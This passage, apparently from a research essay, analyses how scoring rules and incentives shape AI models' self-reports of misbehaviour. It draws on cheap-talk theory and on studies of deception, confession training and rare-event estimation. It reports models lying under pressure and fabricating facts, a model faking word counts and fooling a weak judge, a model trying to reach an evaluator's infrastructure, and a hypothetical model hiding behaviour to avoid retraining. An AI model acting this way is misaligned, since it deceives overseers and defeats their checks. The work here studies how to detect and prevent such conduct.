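In the second case, a model that says it never gives in actually does so one time in five. This false report happens to reduce the chance of giving in from 0.40 to 0.20. With $f(r)=0.3+0.5r$, however, the fixed point is 0.60 and the best-scoring report is 1, which raises the true chance to 0.80. The score rewards the model for making itself more predictable, whether that means giving in less or more.

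The size of the error follows from setting the derivative of the expected score to zero:

$$f'(r)(1-2r)+2\big(r-f(r)\big)=0,$$

which gives

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\left(r-\tfrac12\right).$$

The error therefore equals the slope of $f$ times the report's distance from 0.5. In the first case this is $0.25\times0.15=0.0375$. If the best report is 0 or 1, as in the second case, the formula gives an upper limit on the error. The limit there is 0.25, and the actual error is 0.20. Since reports lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed half the slope.

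Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. In the second case, by the same calculation, the best report under the log score is about 0.18, while the true chance is about 0.29. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which the only fixed point isn't the best report. They also show that if $f$ is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report.

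In simulated forecasts with five outcomes, the report influenced the outcome through a random linear function. The average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10 across 948 completed simulations. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so it isn't directly comparable with a total variation distance.

These results assume a forecaster that knows how its reports affect the outcome. A model could also learn this by trial and error during training. In the first case, the false report's advantage is 0.00125, and a rough calculation suggests that distinguishing it from noise would take about 80,000 runs with each report. In the second case, the advantage is 0.04, and about 400 runs with each would be enough. A weak influence on behaviour is therefore less harmful and much harder to exploit.

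This kind of incentive probably doesn't explain the errors in current models' self-reports. Under the Brier score, it would need a slope of at least 0.5 to produce the average error of 0.25 that Blandfort and Pawar found, and ordinary post-training doesn't score self-reports against behaviour. The problem would arise if developers started scoring them that way.

### A rule for two outcomes, and its price

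With only two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as one likes. Let $G(r)$ be the expected score for an honest report of $r$ when the report has no influence, and let $g(r)$ be the slope of $G$. Every smooth proper rule for two outcomes can be written as $S(r,p)=G(r)+g(r)(p-r)$. Replacing $p$ by $f(r)$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{g(r)}{g'(r)}.$$

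For the Brier score, $g/g'$ is $r-\tfrac12$, as before. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule with $g(r)=e^{Kr}$, which makes the ratio $1/K$ for every $r$. With a slope of 0.25 and $K=25$, the error is only 0.01.

However, this rule penalises the same small misstatement nearly 500 million times as heavily when the true chance is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that penalties vary exponentially under any rule with such a guarantee, and they warn that a model trained on one could be much worse at predicting probabilities where the penalties are small. For a rare kind of misbehaviour, a developer could reverse the rule so that the heaviest penalties apply at low probabilities, but the model would then have little incentive to be accurate about frequent misbehaviour.

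When there are several fixed points, the scoring rule also affects which one earns the model the highest expected score. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. The Brier score gives honest forecasts of 10% and 90% the same expected score, although the 90% forecast usually leads to a run. The exponential rule gives 90% a higher expected score than 10%, and the reversed version does the opposite. If a model's forecasts of its own misbehaviour are self-fulfilling, the choice of rule could therefore determine how often it misbehaves.

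For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if all we know about $f$ is a limit on how strongly it responds to the report. With two outcomes, a report can only move up or down a single line, but with three there are curves of reports that would earn the same expected score if they were honest. A forecaster can move along such a curve and lose little expected score, and it gains if the move shifts the outcome towards something easier to predict. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to it. This matters for self-reports because a model that faces pushback can give in, hold firm or hedge. A developer could ask only whether it will give in, but would then not learn how the remaining probability is divided between holding firm and hedging.

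### Removing the gain from influence

A developer can change what the report influences, or what the training rewards, instead of searching for a better rule. The simplest method is to ask for the forecast in one conversation and test the behaviour in others where the model can't see it. The forecast then can't affect the behaviour, so $f$ is constant and any strictly proper rule works again.

But a hidden forecast is correct only as long as it stays hidden. Suppose a model gives in with probability 0.30 when it has seen no forecast, and with probability $f(r)=0.3+0.25r$ when it has seen a forecast $r$. The honest hidden report is 0.30, but putting that number in the model's prompt raises the probability to 0.375. Users who read the forecast might also change how hard they push. And a model that is good at predicting its own report could work out the number while acting, so hiding the text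 may not remove all of the forecast's influence.

Training can also treat outcomes as if the report did not influence them. The developer collects outcomes that followed the current reports, trains the model to predict them, and repeats. In the case with $f(r)=0.2+0.5r$, a model that first reports 0 gives in 20% of the time, so the next report is 0.20. That report raises the true chance to 0.30, which becomes the next report, and the reports continue through 0.35 and 0.375 towards the fixed point of 0.40. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to reports at or near fixed points.

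Whether training works like this depends on whether it rewards a report for influencing the outcome. If a developer applied RLCR's reward to forecasts that the model reads before acting, reports near 0 would earn more reward in this case, and training would reinforce them. ConfTuner's loss compares every possible percentage with the outcome that occurred, so it would give a report no credit for changing the outcome and should move the model towards 0.40. But ignoring this influence gives the developer less control over the result. If there are several fixed points, which one the model reaches partly depends on where it starts, and as with repeated fine-tuning on measured rates, the process may never settle.

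Conditional forecasts are meant for cases where a report influences the outcome through a known decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes asking for a separate forecast for each value of the variable through which the report affects the outcome. For example, a developer who will use a model's forecasts to choose between two system prompts can ask how it would behave under each. If the forecasts affect behaviour only through that choice, each prompt has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the model reports. This fails if the model also reads its forecasts, because they can then affect its behaviour directly.

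Even when a correct forecast exists, ordinary proper scoring may not elicit it. An example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work applies to the two prompts. Suppose the model holds firm 50% of the time under prompt A and 25% of the time under prompt B, and the developer deploys whichever prompt has the higher forecast of holding firm. Honest forecasts lead to prompt A, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the model reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the developer deploys B, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The forecast for B is correct, and nobody tests the false forecast for A. The developer ends up with a model that gives in 75% of the time instead of 50%. Testing both prompts and scoring both forecasts, whichever prompt is deployed, would remove this incentive but require more runs.

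Boeken and colleagues' other solution suits language models particularly well, because a developer can run them repeatedly from the same starting point. The Brier score rewards predictability through the term $p(1-p)$, so they estimate this term and subtract it. The developer shows the model the same report $r$ in $n$ separate runs and finds that it gives in at the rate $\hat p$. The charge is

$$(\hat p-r)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

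On average, this penalty equals $(r-f(r))^2$, the squared difference between the report and the probability that results from making it. When $f(r)=0.2+0.5r$, reporting 0 now has an average penalty of 0.04, and the honest report of 0.40 has an average penalty of zero. The method needs at least two runs per report, and with few runs the penalty is noisy and can be negative. It also treats all fixed points alike, so a self-fulfilling forecast of frequent misbehaviour would score as well as any other correct forecast.

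Audits are an older way of discouraging false reports. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an expected fine to the score that grows with the distance between the report and the underlying probability. Both cases in the table above fit one of Chan's models, in which the outcome drifts from an underlying probability of 0.40 towards the report. If the expected fine is $\tfrac{k}{2}(r-0.40)^2$, the best reports under the Brier score are:

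| Audit strength $k$ | Best report when the chance is $0.3+0.25r$ | Best report when the chance is $0.2+0.5r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.395 | 0.389 |

Stronger audits bring the report closer to 0.40, but no finite fine makes it exact, because the score still rewards predictability. Chan solves this by replacing the score with constant pay and keeping the audit. The forecaster can then influence only the fine, so its best report is exactly 0.40.

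Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. During training, a developer could subtract the fine from the model's reward, but there is no obvious equivalent after deployment. A larger problem is that the auditor must know the underlying probability at least approximately, and a developer who already knows it doesn't need to ask the model. Audits are therefore useful mainly if a developer can check a small sample of reports and the training carries over to situations where nobody has measured the probability. RLCR's calibration errors were much larger on unfamiliar question sets, so developers can't assume that the training will carry over.

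## What happens to reports when the developer and the model want different things

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is a model's best strategy only if the report affects only the score. But a model's stated rate of misbehaviour can have other effects. Human raters may approve of a low rate, and the developer may use the rate to decide whether to release or retrain the model.

A model can "want" a low estimate in the sense that training has favoured low reports, even if it has no desires. If raters prefer assistants that sound safe, reinforcement learning makes reassuring answers more likely. A developer can also favour low reports without rewarding any answer. Suppose it retrains a model until the model reports a misbehaviour rate below 5%, then releases it. Retraining might change the behaviour, the report or both, so the released model will report a low rate whether or not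 its behaviour has improved.

### A small reward for low numbers

Suppose a model misbehaves at the rate $p$ and knows this. The developer charges it the Brier score for its report $r$, but the report also costs the model $\lambda r$ in lost approval. The expected total cost is

$$(r-p)^2+p(1-p)+\lambda r,$$

and setting the derivative $2(r-p)+\lambda$ to zero gives the best report,

$$r=p-\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

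Since a report can't be negative, a model with a true rate of $\lambda/2$ or less reports zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, a model that misbehaves 30% of the time reports 25%, and any model that misbehaves 5% of the time or less reports zero.

A developer who knows $\lambda$ can correct the first of these reports by adding 0.05. The model would still have a reason to understate, because reporting its true 30% would now make it look as if it misbehaved 35% of the time. The developer can't correct a report of zero, because it could come from any rate between 0 and 5%. This is a serious problem for the worst kinds of misbehaviour, where one case in 25 is far worse than one in a million.

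Developers are also unlikely to know $\lambda$ exactly. If they know only that it is between 0 and 0.2, a report of 25% could mean any rate from 25% to 35%. Making the Brier penalty ten times as heavy would help because it would shrink the understatement to 0.005, and only rates up to 0.5% would be reported as zero.

The log score deals with rare behaviours better. With the same side reward, the best report satisfies

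$$p=r+\lambda r(1-r),$$

so for $\lambda=0.1$ the two rules lead to these reports:

| True rate | Best report under the Brier score | Best report under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.280 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0009 |

Under the log score, each true rate leads to a different report, so a developer who knows $\lambda$ can work out the true rate from the report. But a model that writes only whole percentages would round the last report down to zero.

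*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a more general version of this problem in economics. A sender knows a fact, such as a product's quality, and wants the receiver to believe it is higher than it is. The sender faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. At the top of the scale there is no room left to exaggerate, so the best senders all make the same few extreme claims, and the receiver can't tell them apart. Some of this bunching remains however large the penalty is. For a model that wants to look safe, the scale is reversed, and the bunching occurs at and near zero.

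### Reports that nobody scores

As the penalty for lying falls, more and more senders make the same extreme claims. If there is no penalty and the receiver can't check anything, economists call the messages cheap talk. Most self-reports by language models are currently cheap talk, since ordinary post-training doesn't compare these reports with the models' behaviour.

The standard theory of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model the sender wants a higher estimate than the receiver does, but the mathematics is the same for a model that wants a lower one. Let $a$ be the developer's estimate of the misbehaviour rate after reading the report. The developer wants $a$ to equal the true rate $p$, while the model wants it to be lower by a bias $b$:

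$$U_{\text{developer}}=-(a-p)^2,\qquad U_{\text{model}}=-\big(a-(p-b)\big)^2.$$

The model has some reason to be informative, because an estimate that is much too low is bad for it too. For example, it might gain from being released but lose more if it then causes an incident nobody prepared for.

This conflict rules out exact reports. Suppose the model prefers an estimate $b=0.04$ below the true rate, which is 0.30. If the developer believes every number, the model gets its preferred estimate by reporting 0.26. If the developer learns to add 0.04, the model can get the same estimate by reporting 0.22. Any code that lets the developer distinguish a rate of 0.30 from one of 0.26 also lets the model send the message for 0.26 when the rate is 0.30.

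Coarse messages can still be truthful when the sender and receiver want different things, because the only lies available are too large to benefit the sender. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

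To find the intervals, suppose all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. The developer's best estimate is then the midpoint of the reported interval. Take two neighbouring intervals, from $s$ to $t$ and from $t$ to $u$. A model whose rate is exactly $t$ must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal estimate, $t-b$, must lie halfway between the midpoints:

$$t-b=\frac12\left(\frac{s+t}{2}+\frac{t+u}{2}\right).$$

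Rearranging gives

$$(t-s)=(u-t)+4b.$$

Each interval is therefore longer by $4b$ than the one above it. If there are $N$ intervals and the shortest has length $\ell$, the lengths add up to

$$N\ell+2bN(N-1)=1.$$

Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N(N-1)$ has to be less than $1/(2b)$, and the largest number of intervals is

$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil-\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac2b}\,\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, a bias of 0.12 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing. For $b=0.04$ there are four:

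| True misbehaviour rate | Length of interval | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 |
| 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.655 |
| 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

With a bias of only four percentage points, the developer cannot tell a model that misbehaves 1% of the time from one that misbehaves 48% of the time. The developer can make fine distinctions only between rates so high that anyone would notice the misbehaviour. A model that never misbehaves is also worse off, because the developer estimates its rate at 24.5%. It would benefit from proving that it never misbehaves, but its report can't prove this because a model that misbehaves 40% of the time could write the same one.

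In practice, a developer usually knows beforehand that a rate is low, which limits how much a report can add. A report can credibly distinguish two intervals only if the range of possible rates is wider than $4b$, which is 0.16 here. If the developer already knows that the rate is between 0 and 10%, the same small bias prevents the model's report from credibly narrowing that range.

Both sides would do better with exact reports. With four intervals, the model's average loss is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if it could commit to reporting exactly. Promising to do so wouldn't commit it, because the promise would also be cheap talk.

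Four intervals is also the best case. An equilibrium in which the messages carry no information always exists, even if the two sides want exactly the same thing. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) shows that, when there is no bias, learning from reward rules out many of the least informative outcomes. This is some reason for optimism about trained models, but only when they want the same thing as the developer.

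If a model wants the developer's estimate of a single rate to be as low as possible, whatever the truth is, it can't communicate anything about that rate, because it would always send the message that leads to the lowest estimate. It may still be able to compare rates. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller who cares only about making a sale but can still credibly say which of two goods is better. Similarly, suppose a model wants the sum of the developer's estimates for law and arithmetic questions to be low. If it names the subject where it gives in more often, the developer might estimate 2/3 for that subject and 1/3 for the other. The sum is 1 whichever subject it names, so the model gains nothing by naming the wrong one. The argument fails if the model cares more about one of the two estimates, for example because lawyers are its main customers.

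### What language models say in this game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the sender. Each prompt gave the model a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and explained that a receiver would choose an action after reading the model's message. The receiver wanted the action to match the state, but the model's payoff was highest if the action exceeded the state by a bias given in the prompt. The models sent 39,569 messages.

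The researchers sorted the states into 20 equal bins and measured how much each message revealed about the state, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The last column averages seven models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
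| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed up to 4.5 times as much about the state as the theory allows. In most cases they reported the state plus their bias, rather than the state itself. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state almost exactly.

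If a model did the same with its own misbehaviour rate, it would report 0.26 for a true 0.30. That would be much better for the developer than the message "somewhere below 0.49", if the developer knew the bias. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned to interpret the messages from examples labelled with the true states. A developer would need measured misbehaviour rates to learn to interpret a model's reports in this way.

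It is debatable whether the messages were honest, because most were bare numbers. A message of "0.34" for a state of 0.30 could be a false claim about the state or an honest request for an action of 0.34. One of the three standard prompts told the models that accurate and honest communication was important, and another told them to maximise their own payoff, but the difference between these prompts had a negligible effect. A model weighing honesty against its own payoff should have responded to that difference.

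Habit seems a better explanation. The payoff rule in the prompt defines the model's ideal action as the state plus the bias, and a model can simply write that number down. This would be the best strategy against a receiver who believed everything, but it doesn't require the model to consider how a suspicious receiver would react, as the theory of cheap talk assumes a sender does.

Some of the models were capable of more when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them, in a further test, how many intervals the equilibrium had. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Two other reasoning models did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without reasoning almost never did. These figures come from checking the text of the messages directly. The researchers' original decoding method had misread GPT-5.5's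 seven correct intervals as two.

A model could produce the intervals by recalling a textbook formula, without working out why vagueness might help it. To test this, the researchers also told the models that there were more intervals than is possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%, and GPT-5.5 mostly used labels that fit the wrong number, such as "Interval 9".

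The experiment didn't reward the models for using this skill unprompted. Because the receiver had learned to decode their messages, full disclosure reduced their payoff by only the square of the bias, and the hint to use intervals made them worse off in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness were rewarded. The models also hadn't been trained in the game. The researchers cite simulations in which reinforcement learning agents trained in the game tended to reveal less as the bias grew. People who play such games in laboratories also reveal more than the theory predicts, but they too reveal less when interests diverge.

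### When exaggeration can pay

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models in settings where deception could succeed. One model, the sender, played a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller, and another, the receiver, had to work out the truth. The receiver could check about half of the facts, but only a few at a time and at a cost. The sender was penalized if a check exposed a lie.

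GPT-4.1 mini never misstated a fact, but Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking both invented checkable facts and exaggerated uncheckable ones. The most persuasive models tended to be poor at judging other models' claims, so a model's skill at persuading doesn't reliably predict its skill at judging.

Mahmud and colleagues also varied what the receiver could check for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing and claims carried no penalty, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped fabricating but began to leave out unfavourable facts.

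This is only one pair, and the prompts stated what the sender stood to gain. Still, it shows that a current type of model can adapt its deception to the chance of being caught. A developer who audits a model's forecasts for some behaviours therefore can't assume that its other forecasts are equally accurate. In a self-report, a model could also easily give accurate rates for ten kinds of misbehaviour and omit an eleventh. Asking about each behaviour separately would prevent this only for behaviours the developer has thought of.

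### Lying under pressure

The pressure on a model can also come from the task in its prompt, without any stated payoff. *The MASK Benchmark* measures how often models contradict their own beliefs under this kind of pressure. Its 1,500 human-written examples give a model a reason to make a false statement, for instance in material meant for the public. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral conditions, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree with one another and contradict what the model wrote under pressure, the researchers count what it wrote as a lie.

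The researchers tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The automated labels contain some error, since they matched hand labels in 86% of a sample of 150. Newer models may do much better or worse, but the relation between computing power and honesty may still hold. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to lie more (0.60). Better self-knowledge alone would therefore not make a model's self-reports honest.

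None of the benchmark's examples require a model to report on its own behaviour. The closest to a self-reported rate are the examples on fabricated statistics, which test whether a model "invents or manipulates false numerical data" (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). The benchmark doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model that gave the vague reports described in cheap talk theory would score well.

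In a more encouraging follow-up test, the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had been honest when it answered under pressure. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 84% of the clear cases. This suggests that GPT-4o could often correctly report its false statements once the reason for making them was gone.

### Training models to confess

If a model reports more honestly when honesty doesn't lower its reward, a developer can try to remove any penalty for honesty during training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a request, a system message asks it for a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model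 scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating. In terms of the side reward, OpenAI is trying to set $\lambda$ to zero.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to look as if it had complied. In its confession, it said that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

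OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of all cases, but 44% if it did so in only a tenth.

A second experiment tested whether a model would learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, which got worse while their scores improved. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge. That is plausible for a model that has just cheated and has the evidence in its context. OpenAI calls the work, which used relatively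 little data and computation, a proof of concept.

The confessions concern a single answer that the model has already written, whereas the forecasts a developer would like concern many answers that it hasn't written yet. OpenAI says almost all the missed violations occurred because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that sees giving in to a user as politeness would see nothing to confess. But developers could separate the rewards for forecasts in the same way, by scoring a stated rate with a proper scoring rule and not letting it affect any other reward.

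Separate rewards remove only the incentives that come from the training score. OpenAI wants to use confessions to diagnose problems in its models, and will presumably then try to fix them. A model that had acquired a tendency to protect its current behaviour from retraining would therefore have a reason to hide that behaviour, even if confessing didn't lower its score. The confession reward wouldn't create such a tendency, and the experiment provides no evidence of one. The retraining loop described earlier is a more immediate danger, because a developer who keeps retraining until the confessions stop may end up with a model that still misbehaves but no longer confesses.

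### Developers who prefer a low number

So far we have assumed that the developer wants the truth. But developers sell their models, and a low misbehaviour rate helps sales. Kartik mentions a similar case in finance, where analysts at brokerage firms tend to inflate their recommendations for stocks that their own firm is helping to sell. These analysts have conflicting incentives, because they also benefit from a reputation for accuracy.

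When the developer and the model both gain from a low estimate, the report misleads users rather than the developer. The developer can get a low estimate without lying or training the model to lie, for example by choosing how to word the question. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict less harmful behaviour when a question is about themselves than when the same question is about a generic AI agent, so a developer who preferred the lower figure could ask about "you".

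Choosing which measurements to publish has a similar effect. Suppose a model's true rate is 10%, and its developer tests it five times with 100 runs each. Each result has a standard error of three percentage points. If the developer publishes only the lowest of the five, the published rate will be about 6.5% on average, even though every run was genuine. Users could correct for this if they knew about the other four tests. Outside evaluators who don't profit from sales have less reason to choose the lowest result, but they need enough access to run the tests themselves.

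## The case for measuring behaviour instead of asking

An evaluator who can run a model can measure its behaviour without deciding whether its self-report is honest. If the model reports that it gives in to pushback 10% of the time, the evaluator can stage a few hundred disputes and count how often it gives in. People who favour measurement argue that a self-report can be trusted only as far as it has been checked, and that the result of the check can then replace the report. A report would still help in situations nobody has measured if its accuracy carried over from the measured ones, but in Blandfort and Pawar's training experiments accuracy mostly did not carry over.

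### Reading output probabilities

When a single token settles the outcome, reading the output probabilities once gives the exact chance of each option after a given text, without sampling. Many decisions by AI agents take more than one token to settle. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probabilities of the first token can't distinguish the two actions.

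Written reasoning causes a bigger problem, because a model may settle on its choice long before it writes the answer. Suppose that, after reasoning, the model gives in with probability 0.99 in 35% of runs and with probability 0.01 in the rest. Averaging these probabilities then requires only about 4% fewer runs than counting how often the model gives in. When the model had written only an opening sentence, averaging saved more than two thirds of the runs.

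Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off before they read their models' probabilities, but a model may choose differently without it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast world events. They gave it an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer at once, though its users would rarely run it this way. One pass through the network then reproduced the distribution of its sampled instant answers almost exactly (correlation 0.982), using a small fraction of the compute that reasoning takes. But the instant answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on only 67% of test questions, and on 56% of questions from a different source.

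### Counting runs

Repeated sampling works wherever in the text the decision falls. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $e$ in 95% of cases, an evaluator needs about

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

runs. For a rate of 30% and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 320. A margin of one point takes about 8,000.

Rejecting a bad report can take far fewer runs. If a model's reported rate is 10% but it gives in 7 times in 20 runs, the report is almost certainly wrong, because a model with a true rate of 10% would give in at least that often in only about 1 in 400 such tests.

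The formula assumes that every run uses a new dispute. Suppose an evaluator writes only 16 disputes and runs each one 20 times, and the model's chance of giving in varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 0.20. The margin for the average rate is then about 11 points instead of 5. Unlimited runs of the same 16 disputes would reduce it only to about 10, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few disputes. The disputes also have to resemble the ones that matter. When Blandfort and Pawar measured models on generated substitutes for their evaluations, the results correlated only 0.14 with the models' behaviour in the actual evaluations.

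Measuring a behaviour also requires deciding which runs count as showing it. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to count attempts at cheating, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. If a grader misses one in five instances of a behaviour, a true rate of 30% will be measured as about 24%, no matter how many runs the evaluator does.

Running a model can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to ask about. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert.

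If the model never misbehaves in $n$ runs, the evaluator can only set an upper limit. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. Smoothing would give a single estimate, but that estimate would depend largely on the prior.

### Reading activations

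Researchers can also look for a model's probabilities in its activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of models whose weights they left unchanged. The models read news articles, answered a question about a future event and stated how likely the answer was to be right. Each probe learned to predict from the activations whether the answer would be right. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

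| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the model's stated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its only advantage was better calibration. Answers to which the model gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and a simple conversion table, built from the same outcomes that trained the probe, would correct much of this overconfidence. The GLM results are more impressive because the probes also separated answers better. But after the researchers removed runs in which the reasoning revealed the answer or the confidence, the gain for GLM-4.7-Flash was small enough to be due to chance.

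The probes also helped detect influences that the written reasoning left out. The researchers removed one article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond the usual variation between runs. A probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. When the researchers planted a fake article instead, the model usually treated it as true and cited it openly.

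All these probes estimate whether a forecast about the world is right, not how often a model will give in, refuse or lie. To train a probe for giving in, an evaluator would first have to sample the model repeatedly and label each outcome. The trained probe might then estimate the rate in a new dispute from a single pass. This is plausible because probes that read Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as later readings did. But the new disputes would have to resemble the ones the probe was trained on. On questions from an unfamiliar news source, the calibration error of the Eternis-Forecaster probe rose from 0.044 to 0.140.

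### Behaviour too rare to count

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. Testers would need three million runs without a disaster to rule out that rate, yet a service with a million conversations a day would have about one disaster a day. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand would also raise about a thousand false alarms for every real case.

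A trustworthy self-report would be most useful for rare behaviours, where it could replace millions of runs. It would also be hardest to obtain for them, because a developer needs examples of the behaviour both to train the model to report it and to check the report.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need fewer runs. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers, treating the most probable next token as the model's output. They chose target tokens that the model outputs for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates with over four billion runs per model and type of input, then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

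One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, tests them far more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects for having done so. Each time the output appears, it counts not as 1 but as

$$\frac{\text{how often this input occurs naturally}}{\text{how often the test uses it}}.$$

If one user in 10,000 makes a certain kind of threat, and the model misbehaves in half of those conversations and in no others, the true rate of misbehaviour is one in 20,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would probably show none. If the evaluator instead makes half of the 1,000 test conversations threatening, the model will misbehave in about 250. Each of these is weighted by the real frequency of threats divided by their frequency in the test, $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, and $250\times0.0002/1000$ gives the right rate, 0.00005. But if some other kind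 of user also makes the model misbehave and the evaluator doesn't know it, the estimate will be too low.

Wu and Hilton's other approach splits each observed activation into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible way, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into over four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate in the experiments, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider the second approach promising because it doesn't require finding a dangerous input, and some inputs are practically impossible to find. If a model computed a secure cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given output, yet the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

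Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized models and made a different bet. They assumed that the riskiest queries in a small test already show how risk will grow in a large deployment. Their method has five steps:

1. For each of $m$ test queries, estimate the probability $p_i$ that the query elicits the behaviour, either from output probabilities or from repeated runs.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
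3. Keep the ten highest scores. For the $k$-th highest, the share of queries that score at least as high is $S=k/m$.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S=a\psi+b$, to these ten points. Extreme value theory predicts that the far end of many distributions is close to a straight line on this scale.
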